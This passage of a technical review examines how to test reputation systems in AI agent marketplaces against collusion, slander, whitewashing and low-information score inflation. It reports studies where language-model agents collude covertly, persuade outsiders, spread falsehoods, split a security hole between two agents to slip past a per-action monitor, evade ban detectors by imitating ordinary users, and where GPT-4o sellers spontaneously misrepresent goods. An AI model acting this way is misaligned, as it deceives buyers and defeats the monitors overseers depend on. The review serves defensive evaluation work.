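In the second and third cases, colluders making up a tenth of the population have pushed at least one bad agent over a threshold of 0.5 without submitting any extra ratings. Honest agents still score 1.0 because the colluders no longer slander them, so the colluders cannot reach the top of the ranking this way. But they can beat a particular honest rival if four of them promote the tenth member and the other five slander the rival. The promoted agent then averages 44/54, or 0.81, and the rival, with about ten good ratings and 55 bad ones, drops to 0.15.

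The outcome depends on who submits most of a particular agent's ratings, not on who makes up most of the population. Johnson notes that a few biased agents can dominate a topic with few participants. *Detecting, Representing and Querying Collusion in Online Rating Systems* (2012) describes the same weakness in product reviews, where a detection model can miss collusion if attackers greatly outnumber honest raters on one product. It also warns that colluders can shift a score slowly by posting ratings close to the majority's, which makes them harder to distinguish from honest raters who disagree slightly.

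Random pairing would limit these attacks. *Perceptions and Truth* (2013), which studies how to get participants to report honestly on each other, notes that forming a clique becomes less useful as its members are matched more often with outsiders. Many agent marketplaces do not pair agents at random. In the attack described in *AGNT2*, the colluders decide which of their own agents trade with each other and how often, limited only by the deposits they can afford. In the ERC-8004 registries, any account except an agent's owner or operator can rate the agent without having traded with it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that at least 98.7% of feedback on each of three blockchains came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

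A collusion test with random partners is therefore weak evidence of how well such a market would resist collusion. A better test would let the colluders choose their partners, and would report how many ratings they need as well as their share of the population.

### How the choice of partner affects detection

Chard and colleagues found that the way honest agents choose partners can greatly affect how well Cairn identifies liars. They compared three rules for choosing a partner and scored Cairn's results using F1, which combines the share of flagged agents that are really bad with the share of bad agents that get flagged. A perfect score is 1.

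| Rule for choosing a partner | Detection F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| Trust-weighted: the chance of being picked is proportional to the score | 0.94 |
| Hard trust filter: only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

An F1 of 0.07 is close to complete failure. Even if every agent that Cairn flagged had been a liar, Cairn would have caught fewer than 4% of the liars.

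The filter fails because agents that nobody uses produce no evidence. If a liar gets one job and receives a rating of 0, its score in the simulation drops from 0.5 to about 0.47. The filter then stops sending it work, so no other agent can confirm the bad rating. As the rating fades, the liar's score drifts back towards 0.5 and the confidence in that score falls towards zero, until its record looks like a newcomer's. Trust-weighted choice still gives an agent with a score of 0.2 a quarter as much work as one with 0.8, which is enough for evidence against it to keep accumulating.

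The filter may protect users quite well even when detection is poor, since it sends no work to agents with bad scores. To find out, testers would need to count the wrong answers users received under each rule, which the paper does not report. But the filter also shuts out honest newcomers until they have a record. The simulation's higher shrinkage constant makes this worse, because a newcomer needs two perfect ratings to reach a confidence of 0.2, whereas one would be enough under the default.

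These results are for liars who act alone. Chard and colleagues report their collusion results only for random choice, so the filter's effect on colluders is uncertain. The filter might well help colluders, because they can give each other their first good ratings while honest newcomers wait for a customer.

One way to avoid this problem is to keep giving some work to unfamiliar agents. *DRF* (2025), a framework for assigning tasks to language-model agents, uses an upper confidence bound rule. Such rules give a temporary bonus to agents that have had few trials, so the system tries them a few times before settling on the agents that perform best. As a result, some real jobs go to bad agents.

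### Slanderers and agents that turn bad

Cairn's slanderers answer every request wrongly and rate every peer 0. With random partners, an honest agent's average tends to 1 − s, where s is the share of slanderers. Slanderers average 0, since honest agents rate them truthfully and they slander each other. Honest agents therefore always rank above slanderers, but honest agents' averages fall below 0.5 once slanderers are a majority.

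The simulation shows the same limit. Cairn wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while slanderers were a minority, but it flagged nearly all of them as slanderers approached half the population. A customer who picks the highest-ranked agent would then still find an honest one, but one who requires a score above 0.5 might find nobody to hire. Against a colluding majority, both customers would hire the wrong agent, because colluders raise their own scores and lower everyone else's.

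Camouflage agents answer correctly until they have built up a good record and then answer everything wrongly. Cairn detected 95% of them before the simulation ended, and it detected the rest in longer runs. Detection time depends partly on the agent's record. An agent with 20 fresh perfect ratings must receive 21 bad ones in quick succession before its average falls below 0.5. If it waits three days before answering wrongly, its good ratings count half as much and 11 bad ones are enough.

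The same fading later helps the agent recover. Under trust-weighted choice, a flagged agent gets little work, so its bad evidence fades faster than new evidence arrives. Other agents then start using it again, receive wrong answers and flag it again. With the simulation's settings, Cairn's formula gives an agent with 20 fresh bad ratings and no good ones a score of about 0.14. If nobody uses the agent for nine days, its score rises to about 0.41. Waiting is therefore a slow form of whitewashing that requires no new identity. The 95% figure counts the agents Cairn caught at least once and does not measure the harm they did before or afterwards.

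### An earlier test with colluding witnesses

Long before Cairn, researchers had found that coordinated lying does more damage than independent lying. In *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, Yu (2016) compared the two in a simulated market of 100 service providers. Only 10% of the providers were honest, and the worst 40% initially failed four in five tasks. Consumers chose a provider for each of 200 tasks and could ask 100 witnesses about their experiences. Yu varied the share of dishonest witnesses from zero to 80%.

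In the collusion test, the dishonest witnesses praised some of the worst providers and told the truth about everyone else. The truthful reports gave them a record of accuracy, so consumers were more likely to believe their lies. This strategy is subtler than that of Cairn's colluders, who are scripted to slander every outsider.

Yu compared four methods of using witness reports. NoCred treats every report as true. YS2003 and W2010 are Yu's labels for two earlier methods that discount unreliable witnesses, and ACT is Yu's own method. Yu measured the consumers' average loss, which in this market equals the share of their tasks that failed.

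| Method | Tasks failed, independent lying | Tasks failed, collusion |
|---|---|---|
| NoCred | 31% | 57% |
| YS2003 | 29% | 41% |
| W2010 | 13% | 25% |
| ACT | 9% | 18% |

All four methods did worse under collusion. The effect was strongest when 80% of the witnesses were dishonest. At that level, consumers using NoCred failed about 40% of their tasks if the dishonest witnesses lied independently and about 90% if they colluded.

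ACT coped best because it compares what each witness said about a provider with the consumer's own experience of that provider. Witnesses whose advice leads to bad results lose influence, even if most other witnesses agree with them. This suggests that the majority limit applies mainly to systems that rely only on pooled ratings. Consumers can learn from their own results to ignore a dishonest majority, but only after repeated dealings, which an agent buying from a stranger for the first time hasn't had. Yu's test also somewhat favoured ACT, because the colluders lied by overpraising and ACT has an extra penalty for that, but its failure rate still doubled.

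## What changes when the colluding agents are language models?

The colluders in Cairn's simulation followed a script, whereas language-model agents can invent a plan, persuade outsiders to help, and change the plan when it stops working. They can also agree on a plan and then fail to carry it out, which scripted colluders never do. Testers therefore have to establish whether the agents colluded before measuring the damage.

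### Three ways to set up the test

In the simplest design, testers tell some agents to collude. For example, they might instruct five sellers in a simulated marketplace to raise each other's ratings. This shows how much damage a willing group can do and whether a defence stops it, but not how often agents would collude without the instruction.

A second design gives agents an opportunity or a motive to cheat, but no instruction to do so. The five sellers might get a private chat, or a bonus whenever their average rating rises. Testers can measure the chat's effect by running the same market with and without it. Some of that effect may be harmless, because agents that can talk privately may also coordinate better on legitimate work.

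In the third design, testers leave agents alone to do ordinary work and count how often they collude. This is the most direct way to estimate the rate of spontaneous collusion, but rare events take many runs to find. If agents collude in one run out of 200 on average, there is about a 61% chance that a test of 100 runs will contain no collusion.

Three recent studies mostly use the first two designs. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave small teams of agents a shared task and either told two members to collude or just gave them a private channel. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reused some of those tasks with instructed colluders and added a coding task. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network and an online shop in which a malicious minority worked together. None of the studies measures how far collusion moved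 an agent's reputation score, so they are better evidence of how language models collude than of how well a reputation system would resist them.

| Study | Main models | What the colluders received | Agent reputation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o-Mini and Kimi-K2-Instruct; 19 models in the largest comparison | An instruction, or only a private channel | None |
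| Hagag and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and Llama 70B | An instruction and, in the allocation tasks, a private channel | None in the collusion tests |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with some tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | An instruction, with or without a leader | None; product ratings are a target, but the main results are sales and engagement |

The third design appears only as a comparison. In some of Nakamura and colleagues' runs, agents had neither an instruction nor a private channel.

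### A task with a known best answer

It is hard to tell collusion from incompetence without knowing what the agents should have done. Colosseum therefore uses tasks whose best answer can be calculated. In the main task, modelled on the project-tracking software Jira, six agents divide up software tickets. Each agent has its own skills and available hours, so a ticket that suits one may not suit another. The agents first discuss who should do what, and then each claims a ticket.

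Computer scientists call this a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Several agents each control some of the choices, and a fixed formula turns all the choices together into a total reward. Testers can compare the actual total with the best possible one:

overall regret = (best possible total − actual total) / best possible total

If the best division of tickets is worth 50 points and the agents' division is worth 44, the overall regret is 6/50, or 12%. This measures the harm to the team, but it doesn't show who benefited. For that, Nakamura and colleagues calculate a regret for each agent, holding everyone else's choices fixed:

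agent's regret = reward from its best available choice − reward from its actual choice

coalition advantage = outsiders' mean regret − colluders' mean regret

Suppose the four outsiders have regrets of 3, 2, 4 and 3, and the two colluders have regrets of 0 and 1. The outsiders average 3 and the colluders 0.5, so the coalition advantage is 2.5. On average, the colluders come closer to their best possible results than the outsiders do to theirs.

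The two measures can diverge, because a coalition may take the best tickets without lowering the total much, or it may wreck the project and harm itself in the process. A test that reported only coalition advantage would miss the second kind of attack. In a reputation system, the equivalent would be a group that slanders everyone until the scores are useless, including its own.

Testers could adapt the approach to reputation scores, because in a simulation they know how reliable each agent is. If colluders succeed 60% of the time but score 0.80, their scores are 0.20 too high. If outsiders succeed 90% of the time but score 0.85, their scores are 0.05 too low. The difference between these two errors, 0.25, measures how far the scores favour the colluders. Unlike collusive gain, this measure doesn't attribute an honest rise from a starting score of 0.50 to collusion.

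In the Jira task, each agent makes its final choice only once, so nobody can punish a colluder in a later round or refuse to work with it again. The results may therefore not carry over to markets where agents meet repeatedly and have a reputation to protect.

### Collusion in talk and in action

Colosseum also includes a language-model judge that reads the agents' messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5. Its rating is the average from three different sets of instructions. Comparing the messages with the choices gives three kinds of collusion, which ORBIT also uses:

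| | Coalition gains an advantage | Coalition gains no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordination appears in the messages** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| **No coordination appears in the messages** | Hidden collusion | No collusion detected |

Nakamura and colleagues separate the rows by the judge's rating, while Hagag and colleagues separate them by activity on the coalition's private channel. An innocent conversation on such a channel could therefore count as attempted collusion in ORBIT but receive a low rating in Colosseum.

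A coalition may gain an advantage by luck, or because its members worked together efficiently and honestly, so one run with good results and innocent messages is not evidence of hidden collusion. Testers need to find the same advantage over a baseline across many runs.

### What a private channel does by itself

Nakamura and colleagues first compared six models, testing each with ten random seeds. They gave two of the six agents a private channel and did not tell them to collude. GPT-4o-Mini judged the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-Mini showed direct collusion. Two versions of Kimi-K2 showed attempted collusion, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". The Kimi-K2 agents planned to help each other but often chose tickets that didn't.

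Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini showed hidden collusion. The GPT-4.1-Mini coalition increased its advantage by 18.5% over the baseline, yet the judge found little collusion in its messages. A platform that monitored only messages would have had little reason to investigate these agents.

The average effect looks weaker in a larger comparison of 19 models. The researchers picked the two agents at random, described the private channel in the same way as the public one, and ran each model on the same ten seeds with and without the private channel. The channel raised the judge's rating by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), so it clearly changed what agents wrote. Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there is no clear evidence that the channel helped the two agents gain at the others' expense.

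Even the change in messages is hard to interpret. It is half a point on a scale where 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Under two of its three sets of instructions, the judge also checks whether agents tried to influence others on a different channel. Adding a second channel makes this possible or easier, so the rating might rise even if the agents are no more inclined to cheat.

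Three people rated 36 of the conversations to check the judge's ratings. On whether collusion occurred, the judge's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement). On the two questions about influencing other channels, the correlations were only 0.37 and 0.42. The raters also agreed less with each other on these questions, so part of the problem may be that the questions are vague. A smaller judge model, GPT-5.4-Nano, gave lower ratings, and the effect of the private channel was less obvious in them.

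Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of seeds for GPT-4.1-Mini from 10 to 50. The private channel now raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30), while the judge's rating rose by only 0.13, which fits the earlier finding of hidden collusion. But the researchers chose this model because it had shown a large gain in the 19-model comparison, and a result chosen for its size is likely to be partly luck. If the 50 seeds include the original ten, some of that luck is still in the new estimate. Even a small bias could matter, because the lower end of the interval is barely above zero. The researchers call the result exploratory. A stronger test would use 50 new seeds.

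The judge's rating of the messages was also a poor guide to which models would gain, so a buyer could not use it to predict which would do more damage as colluders. Across the 19 models, the change in the rating had a weak negative correlation with the change in coalition advantage (r = −0.24), which was not statistically significant.

### Agents told to collude may do it badly

Agents told to collude do not always do it well, and advice that sounds more dangerous can make their attack less effective. Nakamura and colleagues tested several versions of the instruction on Kimi-K2-Instruct agents. The simplest told them to maximise the coalition's combined reward, while others added detailed advice on deceiving outsiders. The simple version produced a larger coalition advantage, perhaps because agents given the extra advice spent their effort on deception and neglected the choice of ticket.

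To check whether the Kimi agents did badly because others had already claimed the good tickets, the researchers let the colluders choose first. The colluders did not take the better choices available, and their results did not improve significantly.

Hagag and colleagues found something similar on ORBIT's version of the Jira task. They define coalition advantage as the colluders' mean reward minus the outsiders' mean reward. In the main test without any defence, it was −6.1 (95% interval −11.8 to −0.5), so the agents told to collude earned less on average than the others. No model or network layout they tried gave colluders a measurable advantage. The four defences they tested also made no measurable difference, as expected when there was no advantage to remove.

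These failures do not show that the Jira task is safe from collusion. In another Colosseum experiment, instructed GPT-5.4-Mini agents had a coalition advantage of 3.80, averaged over 40 seeds. The advantage fell to 0.42 when a monitor read their private messages and published any evidence of a coalition. These numbers are not directly comparable with ORBIT's, because the two frameworks define advantage differently and use different instructions. Together, though, the results suggest that a failed attack may be better evidence about the attackers than about the system's security.

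Testers of a reputation system face the same problem. If five agents are told to inflate each other's scores and the scores don't rise, the aggregation rule may be robust, or the agents may have failed to rate each other. Testers can check by replacing the agents with scripted ones that carry out the best known attack. If the script succeeds where the language models failed, the system is vulnerable and the models were poor attackers. The testers should then improve the instructions or try a stronger model before they report a pass.

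### Which agents join the coalition

A coalition's power also depends on what its members control. In Colosseum's hospital task, department agents schedule patients and a provisioner agent distributes scarce supplies. Nakamura and colleagues gave coalitions one of three goals: to benefit quietly without harming the overall result, to benefit regardless of the harm, or to do as much harm as possible even at their own expense.

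Coalitions that included the provisioner reliably achieved their goals with all three models tested. The provisioner could create shortages for outsiders and keep its allies supplied. Coalitions made up only of departments often failed, because they could do little beyond scheduling patients badly.

Most simulations of colluding raters treat every rater as equal, which leaves out this kind of influence. In a reputation system, the equivalent of the provisioner might be an agent that verifies other agents' work, or one whose ratings carry extra weight. A test with ten ordinary colluders could underestimate the threat from two ordinary colluders and a verifier. Testers should vary which agents join the coalition as well as how many.

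### Persuading outsiders

Scripted colluders can only submit ratings, but language-model agents can also influence how honest agents behave. In some Colosseum conversations, a colluder persuaded an outsider to give up a ticket that suited another member of the coalition. In a marketplace, a colluder might similarly persuade an honest buyer that a failed job was the buyer's own fault. The buyer would then leave a good rating that looks independent because no colluder wrote it.

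Nakamura and colleagues tested three persuasion tactics: presenting a bad choice as helpful, claiming authority, and asking for a favour in return. They report that persuasion lowered the colluders' regret in most settings, but in their detailed figures, average regret was lower than in the control in only 13 of 27 comparisons (three models, three network layouts and three tactics) and higher in the other 14. Each setting used only five seeds, so some large differences in either direction may be noise. Persuasion clearly happens in the conversations, but these figures do not show that any of the tactics reliably helps the colluders.

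Repeating a false claim had a clearer effect. In a meeting-scheduling task, several GPT-4.1-Mini agents spread the same falsehood about one colleague, for example that it was away all week. On most network layouts, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars. Total reward changed less, because the other agents could often still arrange reasonable meetings.

This is the closest that Colosseum comes to testing slander. When the researchers gave every agent a trustworthy record of the colleague's real availability, acceptance of the claim fell from 8 cases out of 40 to none, even though the liars kept sending their messages. In a market where agents read written complaints about a seller, the number of complaints could affect a buyer's opinion even if the numerical score ignores repeated ratings. The same defense would probably be harder to use there, because a claim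 that a seller's advice was poor usually isn't as easy to verify as a calendar entry.

### Why monitoring single actions can miss collusion

ORBIT's coding test shows how colluders can divide an attack so that no single step looks suspicious. Two agents fix different bugs in the same software project. Each has instructions to add one part of a security hole, and neither part is dangerous alone. Hagag and colleagues compared this pair with a single compromised agent that tries to insert a complete security hole.

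| Defence | Single attacker succeeds | Colluding pair succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Monitor that judges each action | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also remembers earlier actions | 12% | 34% |

The monitor stopped most of the single agent's attacks but had no measurable effect on the pair. The guardian did no better, even though it had a memory of past actions. In the single-agent test, the attacker ran on GPT-5.4 and the monitor on GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, so a stronger monitor might catch more. The attacks followed fixed templates, so the researchers warn that the results probably overstate how well the defences work.

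Collusion is similarly hard to detect in ratings. A 5-star rating from one agent to another usually looks normal. The evidence of collusion may be that the same six agents keep rating each other, or that they all criticise the same rival on the same afternoon. A filter that examines one rating at a time cannot detect these patterns.

The monitor in Colosseum could read the coalition's whole private conversation, which made its job easier. A company can give a monitor the same access to agents on its own servers. On an open market, colluders with different owners could communicate through channels the marketplace operator cannot read, and copies of one agent under a single owner might not need to communicate at all.

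### Large groups with and without a leader

The coalitions in Colosseum and ORBIT are small. Ren and colleagues studied a much larger group with OASIS, a program that simulates social networks. Their standard setup had 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones, each run by a language model. Each agent was active in about 2% of time steps, so on average two malicious agents acted in each step. They repeated each experiment ten times and counted only the ordinary agents' reactions, so the malicious agents could not raise the measured harm by liking their own posts.

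The malicious agents had instructions to spread misinformation or, in a simulated online shop, to help fraudulent sellers. Some groups had a leader that assigned tasks to the others. In the leaderless groups, each agent could recognise its partners' posts and decide for itself whether to support them. Agents in both kinds of group could also record and share what they had learned.

The leaderless groups did more harm. Their posts received more likes, reposts and approving comments, and their fraudulent sellers made more sales and profit. Ren and colleagues attribute this to independent agents trying different approaches, while agents with a leader tended to behave alike. But the leader was also a language model, and the main experiments used a small one with 7 billion parameters. A more capable leader might have assigned a wider range of tasks and made its group as harmful as the leaderless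 ones.

This result matters for collusion tests because many defences look for agents that behave alike, such as fifty accounts that post identical praise within an hour. Colluding agents are harder to tell apart from satisfied customers when they write different reviews, on different days and for different reasons. A test that uses only centrally controlled colluders may therefore make detection look easier than it is.

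The number of malicious agents mattered even when the total amount of malicious activity stayed the same. A single agent reduced the spread of misinformation. The researchers suggest that one very active agent led the recommendation system to promote only the narrow range of content that agent preferred. Groups of more than ten agents increased the spread significantly, although each additional agent had a smaller effect as the groups grew towards 100.

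### How the group adapted to countermeasures

Ren and colleagues also tested how the malicious agents responded to countermeasures. Halfway through one experiment, the platform began adding a warning to every malicious post. Misinformation then spread more slowly, and the fraudulent sellers' profits in the online shop stopped growing. The malicious agents responded by writing many more new posts, with more careful wording, instead of commenting on posts that already had warnings.

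The paper concludes that traditional interventions fail because agents adapt, but its results are more encouraging. Warnings worked better than the other two measures, even though the agents changed their behaviour. However, the test favoured the defender because the platform labelled every malicious post correctly. A real platform would miss some, and would probably miss more if the agents worded their posts carefully.

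In another experiment, a GPT-4 detector examined agents' past behaviour every ten time steps, and the platform banned those it flagged. Agents that survived noticed the bans and began to imitate ordinary users. As they adapted, the detector's recall, the share of malicious agents it caught, gradually fell. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.7% at the second round of checks to 91.3% at the tenth. Recall is the better measure because 90% of the original population was harmless, and a detector that flagged nobody would have been right about that 90%.

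The agents relied on feedback to do this. When the researchers removed the step in which agents reviewed the results of their past actions, the group did less harm and adapted less. Preventing agents from sharing these reviews also weakened the group. A collusion test that ends after one round, or that wipes the agents' memories between rounds, would miss much of this learning. For a reputation system, testers could show the colluders their scores after each round, tell them which accounts the platform has banned, and continue until the colluders' results stop improving.

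## How is score inflation through low-information activity tested?

Testers keep an agent's quality fixed, increase only its volume of easy, low-information activity, and check whether its score rises. An agent can inflate its score this way without accomplices or false reports, so searching for collusion won't detect it.

### How much does a success reveal?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. When an agent passes a task, the ratio is

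likelihood ratio = chance that a good agent passes / chance that a poor agent passes

Multiplying the earlier odds that the agent is good by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so activity is low-information when its ratio is close to 1.

Suppose 99% of good agents and 98% of poor agents pass a simple file conversion. Each pass multiplies the odds that an agent is good by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, so 100 independent passes multiply them by about 2.8. If 70% of good agents and 20% of poor agents pass a difficult debugging task, a single pass multiplies the odds by 3.5, which makes it stronger evidence than all 100 conversions.

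The Beta rule, which adds one success and one failure to an agent's record before scoring it, ranks these records in the opposite order. The table is based on equal starting chances that the agent is good or poor.

| Record | Beta score | Chance that the agent is good | Chance that it passes the next hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 45% |
| 100 easy passes | 0.99 | 73% | 57% |
| One hard pass | 0.67 | 78% | 59% |

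The score of 0.99 is a fair estimate of the agent's chance of passing another easy task. It misleads clients only if they use it to predict whether the agent will pass a hard one.

A failure on an easy task is stronger evidence than a pass. A good agent fails 1% of the conversions and a poor agent 2%, so each failure halves the odds that the agent is good. With 99 passes and one failure, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.4. Over thousands of tasks, a complete record would therefore distinguish good agents from poor ones, but an attacker can avoid leaving one. A poor agent has a 13% chance of passing 100 conversions in a row, so an owner who drops each identity at its first failure needs seven or eight identities on average to get one with a perfect record.

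The calculation also holds only if the passes are independent. If the result is always the same for a given file, an agent that converts one file 100 times has passed only one test, and those 100 passes multiply the odds by 1.01, not 2.8.

In a simulation, testers choose the pass rates themselves. On a real platform, they have to estimate them by giving the same tasks to agents of known quality, which takes many attempts when the rates are close. They need about 2,300 attempts by each kind of agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 99% and 98% at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer than 20 by each kind should be enough to tell 70% from 20%. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that a task carries no information.

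### Running the volume test

Testers make several copies of one agent, with the same model version, instructions and tools. They erase each copy's memory between tasks, because an agent that learns from practice might deserve a higher score. Scripted agents with fixed pass rates make it easier to keep ability constant. The copies then do different amounts of one activity, for example 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units.

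Each kind of activity needs its own series of runs, since a formula may reward one and ignore another:

| Activity | What the testers increase | What they keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | Number of simple jobs | Difficulty and pass rate |
| Near-duplicate posts | Number of reworded copies | The information in the post |
| Tiny trades | Number of payments | Total amount spent |
| Empty ratings | Number of ratings the agent gives | Number of services it has actually used |

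In the trading series, for instance, one copy might make a single $10 purchase while another makes 1,000 purchases of one cent each. If the second copy gets a better score, the formula rewards splitting payments. The trading partners should have no link to the agent, because otherwise the test also covers mutual rating rings.

The results are easiest to read as a graph of score against volume, with each step along the horizontal axis representing ten times as much activity as the last. A flat line means the activity doesn't affect the score. A line that rises and then levels off means the activity inflates the score up to a limit, and testers should check whether that limit is above the trust threshold.

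For example, suppose that a poor agent has attempted 20 hard tasks and passed four. Its Beta score is 5/22, or 0.23. It then adds easy tasks, of which it passes 98%:

| Easy tasks added | Beta score | Success rate on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 20% |

A good agent that attempted the same 20 hard tasks and passed 14 would score 0.68. The poor agent overtakes it after 34 easy tasks, and most of the tasks after that are unnecessary. A test that started at 1,000 tasks would show a nearly flat score and could miss the problem.

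In a system where old evidence fades, such as Cairn, testers should vary the number of easy tasks per day and continue until the score settles.

### Does the score still predict performance?

Scores can rise without the system becoming less useful. If every agent completes the same easy tasks, all the scores rise, but the ranking may stay the same. Testers therefore need held-out tasks, which every agent attempts but which never count towards its score. They can then calculate how often the higher-scoring agent in a pair also does better on the held-out tasks.

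Suppose a market contains equal numbers of the good and poor agents above, each with 20 hard tasks on its record. If we pair each good agent with each poor one, the good agent at first has the higher score in almost every pair. If only the poor agents then add 100 easy tasks each, the poor agent has the higher score in about 96% of pairs, so choosing the agent with the higher score would be much worse than choosing at random.

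If the good agents add 100 easy tasks too, their average score rises to 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the poor agents. The ranking is again almost perfect, but a client who hires any agent scoring above 0.8 would now accept nearly all the poor agents, whom the client would have rejected before the easy tasks. An exercise should report both the accuracy of the ranking and the share of poor agents above the threshold, because either result can be good when the other is bad.

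The held-out tasks should resemble the jobs for which clients use the score, because whether activity is low in information depends on the decision a client is making. An agent's record on file conversions is weak evidence of how well it debugs, but it is what a client with 5,000 files to convert needs. If the testers use easy held-out tasks, an inflated score may seem to predict performance very well.

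### Why the test needs prolific honest agents

Some honest agents do a great deal of simple work because customers want it. Lowering every busy agent's score would stop the inflation in the tests above, but it would also penalise these agents. Testers should therefore include a group of reliable agents that handle as many tasks as the inflating agents but get them from real customers. In a simulation, the testers know which tasks a customer requested and which the agent's owner created to build up its record, but the reputation system should receive only the information it would have on a live platform.

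A simple defence is to count no more than 20 easy tasks per agent. The poor agent in the earlier example could then raise its score only to about 0.59, below the good agent's 0.68. But the limit also discards useful evidence. A converter with a true success rate of 98% has a 67% chance of passing its first 20 tasks, so it will often look identical to one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 tasks on record, a customer could easily tell them apart.

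For each defence, testers can report separately how much it lowers the scores of the inflating agents and the prolific honest agents. They should also repeat the held-out test for both groups. If the honest agents' scores fall but their work remains excellent, the defence is wrongly penalising useful high-volume work.

Tests that use near-duplicate posts need the same comparison. A weather service may publish thousands of reports that differ only in place and temperature, and a text-similarity filter could easily classify them as spam. A better test would compare those reports with thousands of rewordings of a single report, which give readers no new information.

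### Agents that accept only easy work

An agent that can choose which tasks to accept can inflate its score without creating extra ones. Suppose that 90% of the jobs in a market are easy and 10% are hard, with the same pass rates as before. A good agent that accepts every job succeeds 96.1% of the time, and a poor one succeeds 90.2% of the time. If the poor agent refuses all the hard jobs, its success rate rises to 98%, which is higher than the good agent's.

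Testers can measure how much choosing jobs affects an agent's score by comparing two copies of the same agent, one that must take jobs at random and one that can refuse them. The difference needs careful interpretation, because it is sensible for an agent to refuse a job it cannot do. A system that penalised every refusal would encourage agents to accept work and fail at it. The problem is that the score doesn't show which jobs the agent attempted.

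The score should show more about those jobs than their difficulty. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework for deciding when an agent should hand work to another agent or a person. They describe tasks by eleven characteristics, including complexity, criticality (how serious a failure would be), reversibility, and verifiability (how difficult and costly it is to check the result). They also argue that a delegator's trust in an agent should match what the agent can do. To test for selection, testers could group jobs by these characteristics and compare an agent's record with its held-out performance in each group.

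Tomašev and his co-authors point out that automatic checks can replace trust when a result is easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research requires a trusted agent or expensive oversight. But ratings are easiest to obtain on tasks that are easy to check, so a platform may collect most of its feedback on the jobs where clients need reputation least. The held-out tasks should therefore include some that require expert judgement, even though this makes the exercise more expensive.

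### Ratings that every seller can earn

Sellers in an online shop can also build a reputation by making promises that are easy to keep. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In each round, a seller chose whether to produce high- or low-quality goods and whether to advertise them truthfully. The price depended only on the advertised quality. Buyers discovered the real quality after the purchase and gave the seller a thumbs-up if it was at least as good as advertised and a thumbs-down otherwise. The market displayed how many of each a seller had received.

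When reputation was their only restraint, the sellers misrepresented the quality of their goods without being told to. Lei and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers found the same behaviour. Deception decreased when sellers could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose if a buyer proved the claim false.

Under this market's rating rule, selling goods advertised as low quality is low-information activity. Low quality is the worst a seller can deliver, so these goods always meet their description. If buyers rate truthfully, honest and dishonest sellers both get a thumbs-up for every such sale, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A seller can collect 50 of these ratings and then advertise low-quality goods as high-quality. The displayed total does not show that all 50 came from listings where cheating was impossible.

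To turn this into a volume test, testers could give scripted sellers the same fixed tendency to cheat on high-quality listings and vary only the number of low-quality sales. They would then check how a seller's thumbs-up total affects buyers' choices and whether it predicts honesty in later high-quality sales. The comparison group would be discount shops that sell many cheap goods and also keep their promises about expensive ones.

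Delaying ratings gives a seller more time to profit from cheating. Lei and colleagues' market can hold back each rating for a set number of rounds. With a delay of three rounds, a seller that starts cheating in round 10 receives its first visible thumbs-down in round 13, so buyers in rounds 10, 11 and 12 still see a clean record. Real sellers also behave differently when they are about to leave a market. The researchers cite a study of eBay in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site. Held-out tasks should therefore include some from after the seller has finished building its reputation and has less reason to protect it.

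Sellers can also raise their scores by charging low prices. A test for this would let sellers offer discounts, record how much income they give up for each additional good rating, and then return prices to normal. Honest newcomers use discounts to attract their first customers, so a discount is not in itself manipulation. The test would therefore compare the quality of sales during and after the discount. If quality stays the same, the ratings were good evidence, however little income the seller gave up for them, but a drop means the score was higher than the seller's ordinary business deserved.

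Testers can study whitewashing by letting a seller with many bad ratings return under a new name and measuring how much easy activity it needs to recover its position. Under the Beta rule, eight successes in a row raise a new identity's score to 0.90. An agent that passes 98% of easy tasks has an 85% chance of passing its first eight, so easy activity makes whitewashing easy. In a market with delayed ratings, testers should not allow identity resets during the opening rounds, when nobody has visible ratings and a seller loses nothing by changing its name.

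### AGNT2's claim about synthetic interactions

A designer could try to solve the volume problem by making each additional interaction count for less, as *AGNT2*, a design for blockchain infrastructure on which agents trade, does. Its reputation formula considers both how many interactions an agent has had and how many different partners it has dealt with. Ruan and Zhang, who proposed it in April 2026, claim that once colluding agents have used up the benefit of having different partners, further artificial interactions produce "at most log-linear growth" in their scores.

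Here the term presumably means that the score grows with the logarithm of the number of interactions, though computer scientists also use it for growth slightly faster than linear. If every tenfold increase in interactions adds one point, an agent has 3 points after 1,000 interactions, 4 after 10,000 and 5 after 100,000, so each point takes ten times as much activity as the one before.

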